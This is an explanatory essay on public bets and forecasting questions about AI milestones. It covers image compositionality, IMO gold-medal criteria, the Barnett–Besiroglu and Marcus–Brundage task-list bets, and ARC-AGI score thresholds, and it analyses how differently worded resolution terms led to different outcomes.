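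Marcus gives no evidence that OpenAI trained on the prompts, and one of his tests weakens the suspicion. GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a scene about as complicated as those in the bet but not among its prompts. Alexander, however, reported that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven with a key.

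The two men's examples are therefore fairly consistent. GPT-4o could handle a few relations between objects and made mistakes when there were many. Alexander compares this to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, and expects models to improve when they can draw one part at a time and check it against the prompt. Marcus thinks the failures come from limits inherent in language models. Five short prompts can't show which explanation is right. New prompts that gradually got longer, with one image allowed for each, would be a better test, especially if human illustrators attempted them too.

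The bet also doesn't specify how the model should work. Alexander had predicted that ordinary progress would be enough, while some of his commenters thought the task would need an entirely new paradigm. DALL-E 2 was a separate image generator, but OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, which is also a language model. This can be seen as either the better language model Alexander predicted or, by a sceptic, as a change of design.

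Vitor had said that *truly* solving the problem would be AI-complete. The bet tested that claim only if five correct pictures count as truly solving it, in which case he was wrong, because hardly anyone thought GPT-4o was a general intelligence. He did lose on the practical expectation he had staked money on, but he hadn't claimed that the bet could do more than make people's intuitions falsifiable.

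Marcus ended his reply by offering Alexander another bet, that failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He would have to define "easy", because repeated attempts can help the sceptic too. If a model draws 95% of difficult prompts correctly, someone who tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one failure.

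## The Mathematical Olympiad gold medal: one milestone under several criteria

People who bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) can rely on an exam that outsiders set and grade every year, whereas Caplan writes and grades the exams in his own bet and Alexander initially judged the pictures in his. Each country sends up to six students who haven't started university to the IMO. They get three problems and four and a half hours on each of two days. A complete proof earns seven points, so the maximum is 42. The score needed for gold depends on how the students did that year, and about 8% of them reach it.

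Several bets and forecasting questions were about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025 two companies announced gold-level scores, which met the criteria for only some of these bets and questions.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are AI safety researchers who disagree about how abruptly powerful AI will arrive. In November 2021 they looked for a near-term event on which their predictions differed, and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6, or as problem 3 if the topics suggested that problem 3 would be harder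 for a machine.

They staked no money. If an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted the two men equally would have reason to trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, since his 16% forecast was double Christiano's 8%. If no AI did, the observer would have reason to trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (0.92/0.84). Christiano expressed this as one bit of "epistemic credit" for Yudkowsky or an eighth of a bit for himself. He later agreed with a commenter that it would be unreasonable to tell people to change their trust by that much, because neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

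Yudkowsky and Christiano borrowed their conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a set of rules that a committee of researchers had proposed. One rule required developers to release the AI as open-source software before the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said his 16% was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the IMO in question. Nobody reconciled the two wordings at the time.

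### The terms side by side

The best-known market on the exchange, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, resolves to yes if either man acknowledges that an AI has succeeded, even if the other disagrees. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a long explanation of what he would accept. The table compares his criteria with those of the Grand Challenge and of a stricter market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which covered only the 2025 problems.

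| | Grand Challenge | Christiano's terms | 2025-only market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 4.5 hours for each set of three problems | The same | The same |
| Proof format | Lean, a language in which software can check a proof | Any formal language, or ordinary prose | Formal or prose |
| Human help | The AI gets each problem already written in Lean | People may translate a problem if this makes it no easier | No explicit rule on translation |
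| Who grades | Lean's checker, in under ten minutes per proof | The developer, if its marks look defensible | Reliable publications must report a gold-level score |
| Must the AI exist before the problems? | Yes, and the public must have it | Yes, but it can be secret | No, but it can't have seen the problems |

The Grand Challenge and Christiano also rule out partial credit, which makes their scoring stricter than the real contest's. In 2025, a student with four perfect proofs and most of a fifth could come close to gold, while an AI with the same answers would get credit for only four.

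Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires the winning AI to be open-source. According to the criterion quoted in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, it also accepts only the most recent IMO at the time of the attempt. That post describes a bet with Michael Vassar on similar conditions, but without the open-source requirement. The post favors reaching the milestone and the publicity it would bring, but strongly prefers that the winning AI be closed rather than released.

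### "Built before the IMO"

Solutions to IMO problems appear online soon after the exam. A model trained later may have memorized them, and a developer who has read the problems can adjust the system until it solves them. An open release before the exam prevents both, because anyone can run the same system afterwards. Christiano had dropped that requirement, so he needed another way to establish which system was competing.

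Christiano required that by the time of the contest the software had been written, the computers physically existed, and someone had chosen which version to run. A company couldn't define a hundred systems, or make a hundred attempts, and report the one that won gold, but it could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches if the system itself chose the best answer. Outsiders can't see most of this, so Christiano would trust a company that made its attempt within a week, unless there were clear signs that it had adjusted the system after a failure. Longer delays would make him more suspicious.

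Traders had already argued about the clause. In early 2025, a trader named AdamK wanted someone to run OpenAI's new o3-mini model on the 2024 problems. He thought a gold-level score should settle the market if OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen them. Another trader, Eric Neyman, replied that the model failed the clause because it was newer than the 2024 contest. He thought the answer would plainly be "no" if o3 won gold on the 2024 problems but no AI built before the 2025 contest won gold there. AdamK cited Yudkowsky's wording, under which the technical capability was enough. Christiano then said on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 IMO and expected Yudkowsky to agree.

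Manifold made the confusion worse in July 2024 by changing "by 2025" in the title to "by the end of 2025". Christiano admitted that it wouldn't be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory based on a late-2025 attempt at that summer's problems. He also said that he would have given about 10% instead of 8% if the terms had allowed such attempts. Allowing any past IMO at any time would have raised his probability far more.

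The 2025-only market, by contrast, allowed developers to finish their systems after the exam, provided that they reported a result within a month and the AI had no access to the problems. A trader objected that a company could try many small changes and keep whichever happened to work. The market's creator replied that he knew of no rule that would both prevent this and accept a genuine result from a closed model. He was willing to risk some false positives to avoid missing an obvious success.

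### The results of July 2025

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems had scored 28 points on the 2024 problems, one short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the solutions (Google DeepMind, 2024). Even with another point, the result wouldn't have met Christiano's criteria, because the systems had taken two to three days. People had also translated the problems into formal language, but he allowed that.

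In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each claimed 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, for solving the first five problems. Both used language models that read the official problems and wrote proofs in prose within the time limit.

IMO coordinators officially graded Google's solutions by the same criteria they used for students. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score and calling the solutions clear and precise. Google trained this version of its Gemini model on extra proof data and gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints about the IMO. The coordinators checked the answers but not the system or how Google ran it.

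OpenAI arranged its own grading. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and had to agree on the score, according to the company's statement in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). OpenAI said its experimental model had no tools or internet access. The IMO had invited the company to a version of the contest in Lean, but it declined because it was working on proofs in prose. OpenAI published the proofs so mathematicians could check them.

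Even with official grading, the organisers couldn't verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had intervened, Dolinar told AFP (2025). Terence Tao, a mathematician and former IMO gold medallist, explained why such conditions matter by imagining changes to the students' exam. A team leader might rewrite the questions, let the six students work together, submit only their best answer, or quietly withdraw if they found none. Students who might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could then reliably win gold. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods the company hadn't disclosed in advance.

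Christiano's terms ruled out picking the best of many separate attempts after the fact, but they allowed copies of one system to work in parallel as long as the system submitted a single proof.

| Criterion | Met in July 2025? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, gold | Yes | Five complete proofs in time |
| Christiano, hardest problem | No | Neither company solved problem 6 |
| Yudkowsky, technical capability | Yes | The capability existed before the end of 2025 |
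| IMO Grand Challenge | No | Prose proofs, closed systems |
| Metaculus, open-source AI | No | Closed systems |
| Manifold, 2025 problems only | Yes | Both companies reported within days |

The "yes" entries depend on trusting what the companies said about time and human help, as Christiano evidently did. The main Manifold market was at 45% on 12 July, jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement a week later, and resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation. The Metaculus question was still open on 1 October, when its estimated date was August 2026.

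A third company, the start-up Harmonic, came nearer to the Grand Challenge. *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) claims gold-level performance with formally verified proofs. Harmonic published the proofs after the contest, but the Grand Challenge requires the system itself to be released beforehand.

### Markets that said no

Another market, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved to no on 29 July despite the headlines, because an independent evaluation had found no public model close to gold. A trader pointed to a new paper in which researchers had got a public model to solve five of the six problems. The market's creator answered that they had given it hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He joked that he could get a model to solve all six by putting the solutions in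 the prompt and asking it to repeat them. He also promised to pay "yes" bettors double their lost winnings if the same prompt and models reached gold or close to it in 2026.

Polymarket's contract was on whether any AI would win a gold medal by the end of 2025, but its named sources were the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a separate fund for the open development of mathematical AI. Neither had given Google or OpenAI its prize. Traders put about $1 million through the contract. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a record of the market's trades, shows that the last trades priced "no" at 99.9 cents on the dollar, months after the IMO's president had confirmed a gold-level score.

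The Grand Challenge was a poor choice of source because its rules were only ever a "preliminary proposal". On its discussion forum in July 2025, one member of the Lean community (2025) noted that the new results used no Lean and that nobody could reproduce them. Another replied that the formal rules had never become official, and suggested that the committee relax them. Polymarket nevertheless used the same two sources for its 2026 contract, whose terms appear in Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*

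### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each said their AI had scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 students did so, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said it had sent its solutions to the organisers for grading and that its test rules banned human intervention. AFP quoted no organiser confirming either score, so the evidence is weaker than for Google's 35 points the year before.

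Deedy Das, an investor, said he had given the same problems to four other models and that all of them scored 42. His test has the weakness that Christiano's clause was meant to prevent, since the problems were already public. Still, if even one of these claims is right, an AI solved every problem one year after Christiano's deadline for solving the hardest one.

### Fewer arguments than over the Turing test

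None of this led to the kind of argument that followed Eugene Goostman or GPT-4.5. The IMO takes place every year regardless of any bet, so Christiano and Yudkowsky didn't need to set up a committee, pay judges or recruit human foils. Hundreds of students sit the same paper, which provides the human comparison. The problems are new and aren't designed to help or hurt any particular AI. The proofs also remain available after the exam, so a sceptic who doubts OpenAI's graders can check them, whereas a judge's impression of a five-minute chat is hard for anyone else to check.

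Few people had claimed that gold would amount to AGI, so sceptics also had little reason to dispute it. The parties were unusually willing to settle, too. Christiano had said in advance that he wouldn't quibble over whether a proof deserved six points or seven, and neither man stood to lose money.

### What forecasters thought gold would mean

In 2022 Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to 50%. He warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. By 2025 he thought part of his mistake had little to do with AI. He had first considered gold by 2025 out of reach, then revised that view within a week just by looking at old problems and medal thresholds.

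Those thresholds vary a lot. Christiano estimated that an AI able to solve only the types of problem he considered easiest for machines would win gold in 10–20% of years. Over four contests, it would have a 34–59% chance of at least one gold, assuming the years are independent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) before the 2025 contest. It calls medals "a fickle metric" because the threshold depends only on human scores, and the problems that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for humans.

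The 2025 gold medal threshold was high, so the AIs didn't benefit from an easy medal. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the AIs solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. On this view, the medal gave almost no information about AI progress because the mix of problems was unlucky.

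People also disagreed about what skill at olympiad problems implies about other abilities. The person who proposed the $500 bet expected that once AI could beat people at maths, people would have no fundamental advantage left. A commenter replied that skills that seem to require general intelligence in people, such as playing Go, often turn out not to require it in machines. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled in 2025 that he had arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal but was in no position to help anyone there with research. Daniel Litt, another mathematician, noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. These are reasons to measure research ability separately, as benchmarks such as FrontierMath are meant to do, but they are not evidence that a machine with gold must be bad at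 research.

In July 2025, many observers were most impressed by the method. OpenAI said that its model was a general one with very little training specific to the IMO, which would make the result more relevant to other kinds of reasoning. Marcus replied that the score was only slightly better than DeepMind's in 2024, and that nobody outside OpenAI had seen direct evidence of the generality. The bet couldn't settle whether the model was general, because its terms didn't require that. In 2022 Christiano had mainly worried about losing to a specialised theorem prover, which would have counted just as much under his terms.

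## Bets on lists of tasks: Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, Marcus and Brundage's bet

An Olympiad gold medal was also one of seven conditions in an offer that Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, another AI researcher, posted in April 2022. They were responding to a forum post whose author saw a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they called this estimate strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

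Metaculus's composite questions require a system to pass every test. Barnett and Besiroglu instead bet that no more than one of their seven events would happen, so their opponents would win if any two did.

### Seven conditions, two of them enough

Barnett and Besiroglu offered two versions of the bet, one at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026 and the other at 3:1 odds in their favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030. A forum user called Tomás B. took the first, with each side staking $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, risking $1,500 to win $500.

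The last column of the table comes from a retrospective that Barnett later added below the offer.

| Condition | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every one of the subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark | Guessing scores 25%, so 80% doesn't show great skill |
| A training run for one model that uses over 10³⁰ operations, or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | Likely if spending on computing kept growing at the same rate |
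| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine working |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in the APPS programming test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass its tests |
| IMO gold on Christiano's terms | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed | Still a good test |
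| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

If the seven events were independent and equally likely, each would need only a 23% chance to give the takers of the first bet an even chance of winning. Helm-Burger needed a 75% chance of winning to break even, which means a chance of about 34% for each event.

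Some readers objected that the offer didn't contradict the post it was answering, because someone who saw a 30% chance of dangerous AI within seven years had no obvious reason to take a bet that needed a 75% chance of success. Barnett replied that his conditions fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should have considered them much more likely than that. Others pointed out that an AI could be dangerous through software alone and still be unable to wash dishes. The rule of two partly addresses this objection, because the takers could win without any progress in robotics.

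Barnett wrote that he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but at 3:1 he would still profit on average if he had more than a 25% chance of winning. People who saw only that he was betting against short timelines could reasonably have assumed he expected to win.

Another complaint was that money is worth little to anyone who expects a catastrophe. One reader recommended the arrangement in Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet about the end of the world, in which Caplan paid upfront and Yudkowsky pays him back with winnings if the world hasn't ended by 2030. Another potential taker wanted the offered bet voided if the major developers deliberately slowed down. When someone asked whether OpenAI had already done so by holding back GPT-4 for months of testing, the potential taker wasn't sure.

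### Conceding early

Barnett's confidence fell when Google reported a breakthrough on MATH. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the dataset as difficult, but when he downloaded it, he found that much of it was simple. The previous best score, 6.9%, had also come from a version of GPT-2, already an old, small model. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. A reader offered to replace MATH with something harder, but Barnett declined because he didn't know of a better dataset.

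Barnett had changed his mind about the bet by December 2022, when he wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that he had also substantially modified his broader views and was uncomfortable with his reputation as someone who expected AGI to take a long time. On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he conceded the bet to both opponents.

None of the seven conditions had clearly been met. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but Barnett doubted that it had exceeded 80% in every subject. He was also sceptical that OpenAI would very soon spend $1 billion on training a single model. He conceded anyway because he thought that he would very probably lose and that winning on a technicality wouldn't be interesting. Besiroglu didn't concede until December 2023. One of the winners accepted the money for AI safety equipment but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out unexpectedly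 well.

Barnett had meant the list to be neutral between people who expect AI to transform the economy gradually and people who expect almost no economic effect until a sudden takeoff. He thought both groups should expect high benchmark scores before AGI. The list therefore left out economic impact, which he cared about most, and he saw "a huge gap" between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy. After he conceded, a reader argued that he should now accept the claim he had bet against, that dangerous AI was three to seven years away, but he refused. His median date for AI "radically" transforming the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047, and his date for high scores on college exams from 2030 to 2025.

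The benchmark and mathematics conditions were later met, while the robot and Tesla conditions remained unmet for longer. That fits Barnett's view that AI does well on benchmarks before it has practical effects, although two items are not much evidence. It is better evidence that he and Besiroglu had chosen easy benchmarks, which he readily admitted. He was surprised that more people hadn't taken the bet.

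### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

Gary Marcus's list developed over two and a half years of public offers to Elon Musk, who didn't answer them. In 2022 Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, proposed a $100,000 bet on five tasks, which he had adapted from work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Musk would win if AI could do three of them in 2029:

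- follow a film and explain its characters and their motives
- do the same for a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- translate any published mathematical proof into a form that software can check

Other people added to the stake, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the challenge at five times the original amount in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In June 2024 Marcus clarified that one system had to do all three tasks, since three specialised systems would not be general.

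By then Musk had made a stronger prediction, that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him a $1 million bet, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised this to $10 million, as Marcus announced in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Marcus didn't need a fixed list this time. He argued in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he would win by finding just one piece of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI couldn't. He gave 14 examples, from making coffee in a stranger's kitchen to scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, and thought there might be thousands more.

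The second bet would have been much harder for Musk to win than the first. If AI had an 80% chance of managing each of the five tasks from 2022, independently, Musk would have had a 94% chance of winning that bet. If AI had a 99% chance at each of 100 tasks, it would still have only a 37% chance of managing them all. The second bet was so hard because Musk himself had claimed that AI would be smarter than everyone at everything, and a single failure would disprove that.

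### Ten tasks, eight required

On 30 December 2024, Marcus finally found an opponent in Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years working on AI policy there. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they combined the two earlier lists but removed all the physical tasks, because hardware is unpredictable and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

| Task | First proposed | How to judge it |
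|---|---|---|
| Convert arbitrary published proofs into checkable form | 2022 | Mostly by machine |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | 2022 | By measurement |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 | By measurement |
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh | 2022 | By questions, with some taste |
| Follow a new novel, beyond the literal text | 2022 | By questions, with some taste |
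| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions | 2024 | By fact-checking and taste |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | 2024 | By fact-checking and taste |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | 2024 | By taste |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | 2024 | By taste |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | 2024 | By expert opinion |

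Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. It must do the last three with little or no human help. Using ten completely separate systems doesn't count, but developers can tailor a system somewhat to a task, since people also prepare for particular tasks, for example by watching films before they write good screenplays.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Each also promised to donate his own stake to a charity of his choice if he wins, so $22,000 goes to charity either way. At these odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning for the bet to be worthwhile, while Marcus needs about 9%. According to a note on the bet, readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

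A panel of judges that both men accept will decide, and it can take months and consult anyone. The panel has to consider whether a task was *feasible* at a modest cost, with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work as a guide. Brundage therefore doesn't lose a task just because no company attempted it. A lack of attempts has kept *Montezuma's Revenge* unresolved at Metaculus.

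Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. But hardly anyone could do eight of these tasks, so Brundage could lose the bet even if an AI matched ordinary people at all intellectual work. One reader told Marcus that he had got a good deal, because books, screenplays and discoveries at this level were closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

### What the required number does

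If each of n independent tasks has probability p, the chance of exactly i successes is C(n,i) pⁱ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks from n. Adding this up from i = k to n gives the chance of at least k successes. For ten tasks:

| Chance of each task | All ten | At least eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 0.80 | 11% | 68% |
| 0.89 | 31% | 91% |

If the chance of passing each task is 0.8, being allowed to fail two makes success about six times as likely. The result is also very sensitive to p. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, compared with the 91% he needed. On this simple model, those figures correspond to a 60% and an 89% chance of passing the typical task, which is a much smaller gap.

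Like Metaculus's tests, though, the tasks are not independent, because faster progress would help with all of them. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each task has a 95% chance of being passed if progress is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. The average is still 80%, but the chance of passing all ten is 31%, up from 11% if the tasks were independent, and the chance of passing at least eight falls slightly, from 68% to 63%. When the tasks are equally hard, correlation makes success much more likely if every task must be passed, but it may have little effect or even make success less likely if some failures are allowed.

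A specific weakness in a model can also make it fail more than one task. A model that invents facts will probably fail both the biographies and the legal briefs. One that writes dull prose will probably fail both the books and the screenplays. Brundage would then need the model to succeed at all eight remaining tasks. If it had an 80% chance at each, he would have only a 17% chance of winning.

### Where the tasks stood in late 2026

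In early 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks on the list by the end of that year. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded this correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. On 2 September 2026, before most of the evidence from mathematics arrived, Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*.

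Zvi reported in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open mathematical problems, along with many others, using an average of three hours of computing per question. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. In late November he reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

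These results make the proof task look achievable, but they don't complete it. A clarification made after Daniel Litt raised objections requires the AI to formalise 20 papers from different areas and get all 20 right. A system that succeeded with 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time. Formalising results of one's own choosing is also easier than formalising whatever papers the judges pick. A person still has to check that each formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement.

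The discovery task sounds much harder but may be closer to completion. Marcus originally described it as something the most skilled people do "at least occasionally", so one or two successes might be enough. If the report about the Riemann hypothesis is right, the result is clearly important enough. The judges would still have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, whether the proof changed a paradigm, and how much Alpoge contributed.

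In 2025 Besiroglu, this time betting on fast progress, wagered with Litt that within five years AI would produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* at no more than $100,000 each. Litt has since lost confidence in his scepticism, and by August 2026 he had conceded early, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported.

For most of the other tasks, success once isn't enough. A model that invents a case in one legal brief out of 100 might write a flawless brief today, but it would have a 63% chance of inventing a case in at least one of its next 100 briefs. Marcus still lists making things up among the main failings of current AI. The wording for briefs and biographies doesn't specify how many the judges should check. The wording for novels and code includes the word "reliably" but gives no number.

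The task of writing a large program raises the same difficulty. In *AI #190*, Zvi described Scion, a replacement for the code-hosting service GitHub that a small team at Anthropic built in five months. Scion is good evidence that AI-assisted teams can build big systems, but the task requires working from a non-expert's description, and nobody claims that Scion is bug-free. Few human programmers write 10,000 lines with no bugs at all, so the judges will probably have to decide what rate of bugs to accept.

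The best evidence on the video game task is GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Those environments are much simpler than most commercial games, and Astra's run through *Portal* used help that the judges might not allow. Still, "approximately zero" looks too harsh for this task.

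AI could probably do the film and novel tasks too. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030. A fair test needs books and films that no model has trained on, new questions about them, and a way to judge whether a model correctly identified when to laugh. Without such a test, the panel would have to rely on impressions.

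Books and screenplays look hardest for Brundage. In his November newsletter, Zvi called AI "remarkably bad" at writing. *hurtling through 2026*, a check of another forecaster's list, similarly found that AI working from a one-paragraph prompt had probably met the lower standard for games, but clearly couldn't yet write a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as an acclaimed one. Judgments like these depend on taste, and readers may mark a book down if they know a machine wrote it, but the terms of the bet don't require blind judging.

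Brundage has a year left to win the bet. In 2025 he predicted "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. In August 2026 Musk changed his own prediction, and now expects AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the same date. If nobody has tried to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book with AI by the end of 2027, the judges will have to estimate whether $1 million of computing could have produced one, or arrange an attempt themselves.

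## Benchmark scores as criteria: ARC-AGI and the tests that were later corrected

The judges in Marcus and Brundage's bet may have to decide whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, seem to avoid such judgments because a score either meets a threshold or doesn't. Metaculus's strong AGI question and Barnett and Besiroglu's offer both relied partly on score thresholds for MMLU and APPS.

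In 2024, a prize and several forecasting questions used the same threshold, a score of 85% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. An AI system exceeded 85% that December, but this did not count as success under all of their rules.

### The puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. He had defined general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, so he wanted problems that nobody could prepare for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialised knowledge. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on one set of puzzles, and that GPT-3 scored zero on another.

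The original version of ARC-AGI has 400 easy puzzles for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation, all public. Another 100 are private and 100 more are "semi-private". The semi-private set exists because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, can't test a closed commercial model without sending puzzles to the company's servers, where they might leak into training data. The foundation keeps the private set for competition entries, which run on a machine with no internet access.

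The choice of evaluation set can decide a bet. One 2024 entry scored 62.8% on the public set but 47.5% on the semi-private one, so it would have met a threshold of "50% on ARC-AGI" on the first set but not on the second. ARC Prize considers a system overfitted, or too closely adapted to the published puzzles, if the two scores differ by more than ten percentage points.

### Four versions of 85%

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published results for an early version of OpenAI's o3 in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The model scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with six samples per puzzle, which cost about $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which cost $4,560 per puzzle. On the public evaluation set, it scored 82.8% with six samples and 91.5% with 1,024.

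Two Metaculus questions had almost the same title, *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) and *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024). Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, a market with more conditions, also used 85%, as did ARC Prize's Grand Prize.

| Criterion | Stated conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "by what year" | Title: "at least 85% on Francois Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus" | Resolved to 20 December 2024 |
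| Metaculus, "when" | Title has the same percentage and benchmark | Still open in November 2025 |
| Manifold | Public evaluation set; running cost of roughly $10,000; no heavy overfitting | Resolved to no for 1 January 2025 |
| 2024 Grand Prize, $600,000 | Private set; one P100 graphics processor for under 12 hours; no internet; open source | Unclaimed |

The first Metaculus question had only four forecasters, whose median date was July 2026. OpenAI had not won the prize, although someone who read about the question's resolution could easily have assumed so. The 2024 competition had closed on 10 November, and o3 could not have entered anyway. Chollet and colleagues valued the computing available to each entry at $10, or ten cents per puzzle, and the o3 run that scored 87.5% cost about 46,000 times as much.

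ARC Prize limited computing to target efficiency, which is part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. On that definition, spending thousands of dollars on a puzzle that a person would solve for about $5 is a shortcoming. The open-source rule was meant to make researchers share their methods. Even if o3 had been cheap enough, OpenAI would have had to publish it to win, although publishing a model doesn't make it more intelligent. The best entry in the competition scored 55.5% and won nothing because its team kept the code secret.

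Leaving out the cost limit also creates a problem. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method in which GPT-4o writes and tests computer programs could reach 85% if it tried about 100 million programs per puzzle. They concluded that a score measures a method together with its computing budget. By the end of 2024, a large ensemble of cheap competition entries could also score 81% on the private set, which is a good reason to doubt that reaching 85% ever required general intelligence.

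### What a $10,000 limit means

Ryan Greenblatt, who created the Manifold market, included a cost limit but admitted that he didn't know how to apply it to a model with no public price. This didn't affect the outcome, because o3's cheaper run fell 2.2 points short and its higher-scoring run was clearly too expensive. After seeing how close the cheaper run came, one trader regretted trading before reading the detailed rules.

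If the cheaper run had reached 85%, whether it qualified would have depended on the prices used to calculate its cost. The run used 111 million tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies charge for their models. Its cost on the day of the announcement was $6,677, according to Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. ARC Prize later estimated the cost from the prices of other OpenAI models, and its page now lists $66,772, or about $600 per million tokens. The page's newest rate is $80 per million, which would make the cost $8,880, though ARC Prize hasn't applied that rate to this run. The first and third of these costs would have been within the limit, but the second would have exceeded it.

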